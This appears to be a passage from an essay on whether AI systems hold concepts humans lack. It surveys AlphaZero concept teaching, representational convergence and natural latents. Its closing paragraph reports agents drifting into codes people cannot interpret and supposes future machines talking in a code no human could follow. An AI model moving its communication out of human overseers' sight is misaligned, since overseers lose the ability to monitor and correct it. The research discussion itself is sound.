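
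Pierucci and colleagues use a looser test. They look for distinctions inside language models for which humans currently have no adequate concept, and they hope that people will eventually understand some of them. A concept could thus stop counting as alien once somebody learned it. On the strict definition, a concept that somebody later learned was never alien.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

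The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program built by Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

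They assumed that AlphaZero represents a concept as a direction in its activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones that it had explored. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations t moves into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in a worse one. They looked for a vector v that satisfied

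v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t,

and chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. Such a vector picks out something that is at least as strong at every step of the preferred plan as in the alternative. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Nobody had to say in advance what the something was.

Many of the vectors were likely to be useless or to represent ideas that players already had, so the researchers filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. It learned more from them than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, and it soon reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. The filtering removed 97.6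 per cent of the vectors.

The other filter tested for novelty by keeping a vector only if the researchers could rebuild it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining vectors. The researchers had some reason to expect new ideas, because in one late layer the activations for AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, while those for the same number of positions from human games varied in 7,857.

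Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They tried about four puzzles for each concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
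| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with this average imply one of at least 0.3. The result is still evidence of learning, but weaker evidence than they suggest.

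A bigger problem is that the study had no control group for the grandmasters. The software student learned less from random positions than from examples of a concept, but nobody made the same comparison for the human players. The grandmasters may have learned only to expect odd answers, and so started looking for odd moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but reply that players at this level look for non-obvious moves anyway.

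In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king before retreating it to the same square. The pawn move meant that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept and two of the next four, and called the idea "useful" but "not natural".

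Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what the puzzles on this concept had in common. Yet a player who solves new puzzles after studying examples has begun to use the concept, just as people recognise faces they cannot describe. We may therefore be able to grasp a machine's concept even if nobody can put it into words.

The experiment cannot show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond human players, because the researchers kept only concepts that a student could learn. The discarded concepts might have been noise, familiar ideas, or tricks that worked in a single position, but some might also have been ideas that neither the student nor a grandmaster could learn from examples.

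### Words for contents we do not have

If examples fail, we can still introduce a word for the concept. Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system sifts medical records, weather reports, court judgments and location data, and finds a common factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be an unnoticed parasite, or it might not fit categories such as "disease" or "violence" at all.

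We could define "gloobish" as "having the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". People could then warn one another about gloobish birds, but they would have only an outsider's description of the content. Cappelen and Dever compare this with defining "iliadic" as whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. Someone who knows no Greek gains no more from this definition than she would from quoting the line.

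To acquire the content itself, we would need our word to mean what the system's signal means. People often achieve this by deferring to experts. A patient can use the name of a disease correctly while leaving it to doctors to say what the disease is. Cappelen and Dever doubt that this will always work with machines, since deferring to someone may require thinking that they know more, and a machine may not know anything.

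They also propose "bridging", which means finding a content of our own that does a similar job. For example, "I am in pain" reports pain instead of expressing it, so it differs in meaning from "ouch". Still, someone who heard every "ouch" as "I am in pain" would understand most of what was going on.

Davidson, who argued that nothing could count as evidence of a radically untranslatable language, would ask how we know that the red light expresses a category. If the light in this story reliably predicts who will die young, the system is tracking something, and we can check this without translating anything. That does not prove that the system has thoughts, but it shows that we can have evidence of a distinction before we can express it.

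Cappelen and Dever separate the question of which contents a system has from metasemantics, the question of what gives it those contents. On one view, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses connects our use of the name to him. Other views appeal to speakers' intentions or to conventions, which an AI system might lack. They suggest that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" may depend on how Common Crawl, the web archive used in its training, extracts and stores text. The two questions are independent, because a system could have familiar thoughts through an unfamiliar mechanism or thoughts we do not have through a familiar one.

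There has to be some limit on what can fix meaning. Otherwise someone could insist that the position of the quartz crystals in a pet rock means that it is snowing. Cappelen and Dever argue that a mechanism can fix meaning only if it gives a system states that can play the role of contents, such as letting us assess how well the system acts and updates. They compare this with recessions. In a society without banks or wages, a collapse in barter could be a recession, but a universal need for haircuts could not.

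This limit is sensible, but it makes the strangest cases harder to believe in. The less a system's states function like our mental contents, the less chance we have of finding a way to understand them, but also the less reason we have to call them contents at all.

### Finding a distinction before interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking directly for unfamiliar distinctions. They use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but that has no adequate human counterpart. A model can have great ability, strange goals and surprising ideas without having xeno-representations, since people may understand all of these once they encounter them.

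Their proposal depends on separating identification from interpretation. Researchers have identified a representation when they can say how to find it, reproduce it and alter it with predictable effects. They have interpreted it when they can say in human terms what it distinguishes. Astronomers similarly gave a catalogue number to a source of radio waves before anyone knew what was emitting them.

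Current methods may miss such representations because they start or end with human language. Researchers who look for persona vectors start with a trait they can name, and methods that turn activations into text produce human words. Pierucci and colleagues compare the situation to Enrico Fermi's puzzle about why we see no sign of extraterrestrials. A model could represent a vast number of distinctions, yet researchers keep finding familiar ones, perhaps because they look for those.

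They imagine, for example, a feature in a model that responds to four things: a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a program. "Something overturned an expectation" roughly describes all four, but the model might be grouping them by a more exact relation that we have no concept for.

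To be a candidate, a structure must turn up reliably in different contexts, and altering it must change what the model computes or does. Researchers should find candidates in one set of data and test them, by a fixed procedure, in another. If Z is the internal variable and Y is a measurable outcome, they ask whether

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)),

where "do" means that the researchers set Z themselves and do not merely observe it. They should compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size, since almost any large disturbance will alter a model's output. The outcome can be as odd as an increase in how often the first and fifteenth words both contain the letter "a".

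The remaining requirement is that attempts to label the structure give weak or unstable results while the structure stays the same. This requirement is the least reliable part of the test, because the labelling method may be poor or the structure may combine several ordinary concepts. The chess experiment suggests that people could also learn the distinction from examples even if nobody could name it. Researchers should therefore try to teach a candidate to people before calling it inexpressible. Even if that failed, someone might later find a better way to teach it.

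Pierucci and colleagues do not report finding any xeno-representations. Their examples are hypothetical, and one, an "echoid" that makes distant words more likely to share a letter, would be easy to describe once somebody noticed it.

A distinction that no experiment could identify is even harder to investigate. If a mind uses the distinction, the distinction must affect something, so we might notice that we could not fully predict the mind's behavior. But noise or many ordinary causes would look the same to us. We could never show that a mind had no such concepts, and we would have no particular reason to think that it had one.

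### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that the distinctions a model could draw outnumber those we could describe. A network of only ten units, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. Every distinction divides these states into those that have some property and those that lack it, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible distinctions, a number with 309 digits.

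If the units can take any value on a continuous scale, there are infinitely many states. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, so we could put them all in one endless list. Georg Cantor proved that no such list could include every set of states. Some distinctions between states therefore have no finite description in any language, including mathematics and computer code. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so every distinction between their states has a description, even if it is only a list of the states. Most of those lists would be far too long for anyone to write down.

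The mathematics is sound, but it does not show which distinctions a mind uses. A room's temperature can also take infinitely many values, and there are more ways to divide those values than there are descriptions. A thermostat uses only one division, between temperatures above and below its setting. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most possible distinctions are arbitrary and that only experiments can show whether trained models use any that we cannot express.

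A language model cannot use indescribable concepts. A trained model consists of a finite file of numbers and a finite program that runs it. The model draws every distinction by that calculation, so the file and the program already describe the distinction completely. We may still lack a description short enough to think with, and a correct definition with a million clauses may be useless to us. But the argument gives no example of an inexpressible concept in a real model.

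Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people could understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligences, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. In its weak form, people could understand most of the important behaviour. They say that research on the inner workings of models can succeed only if something like the weak form is true, but they give no argument for it, and they leave it to others to define which intelligences the principle covers.

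They compare the idea with universality in computing, where one general-purpose machine can imitate any other. That comparison supports less than it might seem to, because a person can carry out a computation without understanding the result. With enough paper, she could do every multiplication behind one of AlphaZero's moves, arrive at the same move, and still have no idea why it was good, like the child in Edward's example who understands every rule of chess but cannot follow a forced checkmate.

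### Whether models come to represent the world alike

If all capable minds in our world had to form roughly the same concepts, few concepts would be beyond our grasp. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. They suggested that this happens because the networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality.

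To test this, researchers give one model a set of photographs and another the matching captions, then compare the models' activations. Global measures are based on the pattern of relations among all the items. Local measures are based only on whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both models, for example whether a wolf is close to a dog in each.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can score higher on such tests by chance. One reason is width, the number of values in each activation. Suppose two unrelated models produce lists of d₁ and d₂ numbers for each of n items. Under simple assumptions, a standard measure of the overlap between them averages

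d₁d₂ / (n − 1),

so it rises with width even though the models have nothing in common. Measures of shared neighbours have a much smaller problem. If researchers compare the k nearest neighbours of each item, chance agreement averages k/(n − 1), whatever the width. With ten neighbours and 1,001 items, that is 1 per cent.

Depth also matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance matches will usually score higher than the best of 144.

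Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so they no longer match the photographs, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They count only similarity that exceeds what shuffled data normally produce. After this correction, the growing global similarity largely disappears. The models' representations still match in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

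Minds can agree about which things are most alike and still have quite different concepts. As Pierucci and colleagues note, Russian speakers must choose between separate words for lighter and darker blue, while English speakers can use one word for both. The two groups could still agree about which shades are most alike.

Even complete agreement between models would not show that humans could understand them. Dogs may all agree about which trails smell alike, but this does not help us smell the resemblance. Similarly, two models might share a distinction because it helps both predict the world, even if no human could learn it. They might also agree because both learned from photographs people took and sentences people wrote, in which case their agreement is little evidence about minds that learned from other sources.

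AlphaZero is better evidence of convergence because it never saw a human game and was not rewarded for playing like a person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations after training. The game itself apparently makes some ideas useful to anyone who plays it well. The concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from the same program suggest that a mind can have most of our ideas about a subject as well as others that we lack.

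Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in its deeper layers. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". This may be right, but the network might instead drop information about the centre in its deeper layers because it has already used that information to help choose a move.

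### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that, under three conditions, some concepts must carry over from one mind to another. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each explain their observations using latents, quantities they infer rather than observe directly.

1. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about certain observations, and divide those observations into the same parts.
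2. Each agent's latent accounts for everything the parts have in common. Once we know the latent, learning about one part tells us nothing more about the others.
3. We could work out Alice's latent from any one part alone.

The temperature of a gas is a good example. Take two well-separated regions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. We can work out the temperature from a detailed description of either region. Once we know the temperature, knowing exactly how the molecules move in one region doesn't help us predict how they move in the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both these properties a natural latent.

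Many useful quantities fail one of the conditions. The bias of a die accounts for everything its rolls have in common, but nobody can work out the bias from a single roll. Every patch of a photograph of a bicycle's frame shows the bicycle's colour, but the patches might also share lighting, which the colour does not account for.

If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, however strange the rest of his model is. The proof is simplest with two parts. Each part contains the information that fixes Alice's latent, so the parts share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything the parts share, so it must contain the information too. If Alice's latent could not be recovered from each part, she would have no such guarantee, because Bob could use a complete description of one part as his latent. The result also holds approximately when the conditions are nearly met, which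 matters because exact natural latents are rare.

This is the strongest argument for shared concepts considered so far, because it does not depend on human psychology or on what any particular models have learned. If posthumans predicted how gases behave as we do, and their model accounted for what different regions of a gas have in common, it would contain the information we call temperature.

However, the theorem guarantees much less about concepts that posthumans would have and we would not. Bob's latent determines Alice's but may contain much more. If we are Alice and the posthuman is Bob, he could have our concept of temperature along with others that we could never work out from it. If the posthuman is Alice, we can recover her natural latents from our model only where we already predict the same observations as well as she does. A mind that understood more than we do, or sensed things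 we do not observe, would differ from us in those predictions.

The theorem also doesn't cover how hard a translation would be. Our information might be enough to determine a posthuman's latent, but the calculation could take a person a thousand years. Some observations have no natural latent, even an approximate one, so two minds could explain them equally well, yet neither could derive the other's terms from its own.

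Shared information does not guarantee a shared language either. Pierucci and colleagues describe experiments by Kottur and others in which software agents that learned to cooperate developed codes that worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. In experiments by Lee, Cho and Kiela, agents started with human language but drifted away from it when their training rewarded only success at a task. Extra training on grammar and meaning could prevent this drift. Machines that had left the Wide Human would have no users to demand such training, so they might still track temperature much as we do but discuss it in a code that no human could follow.
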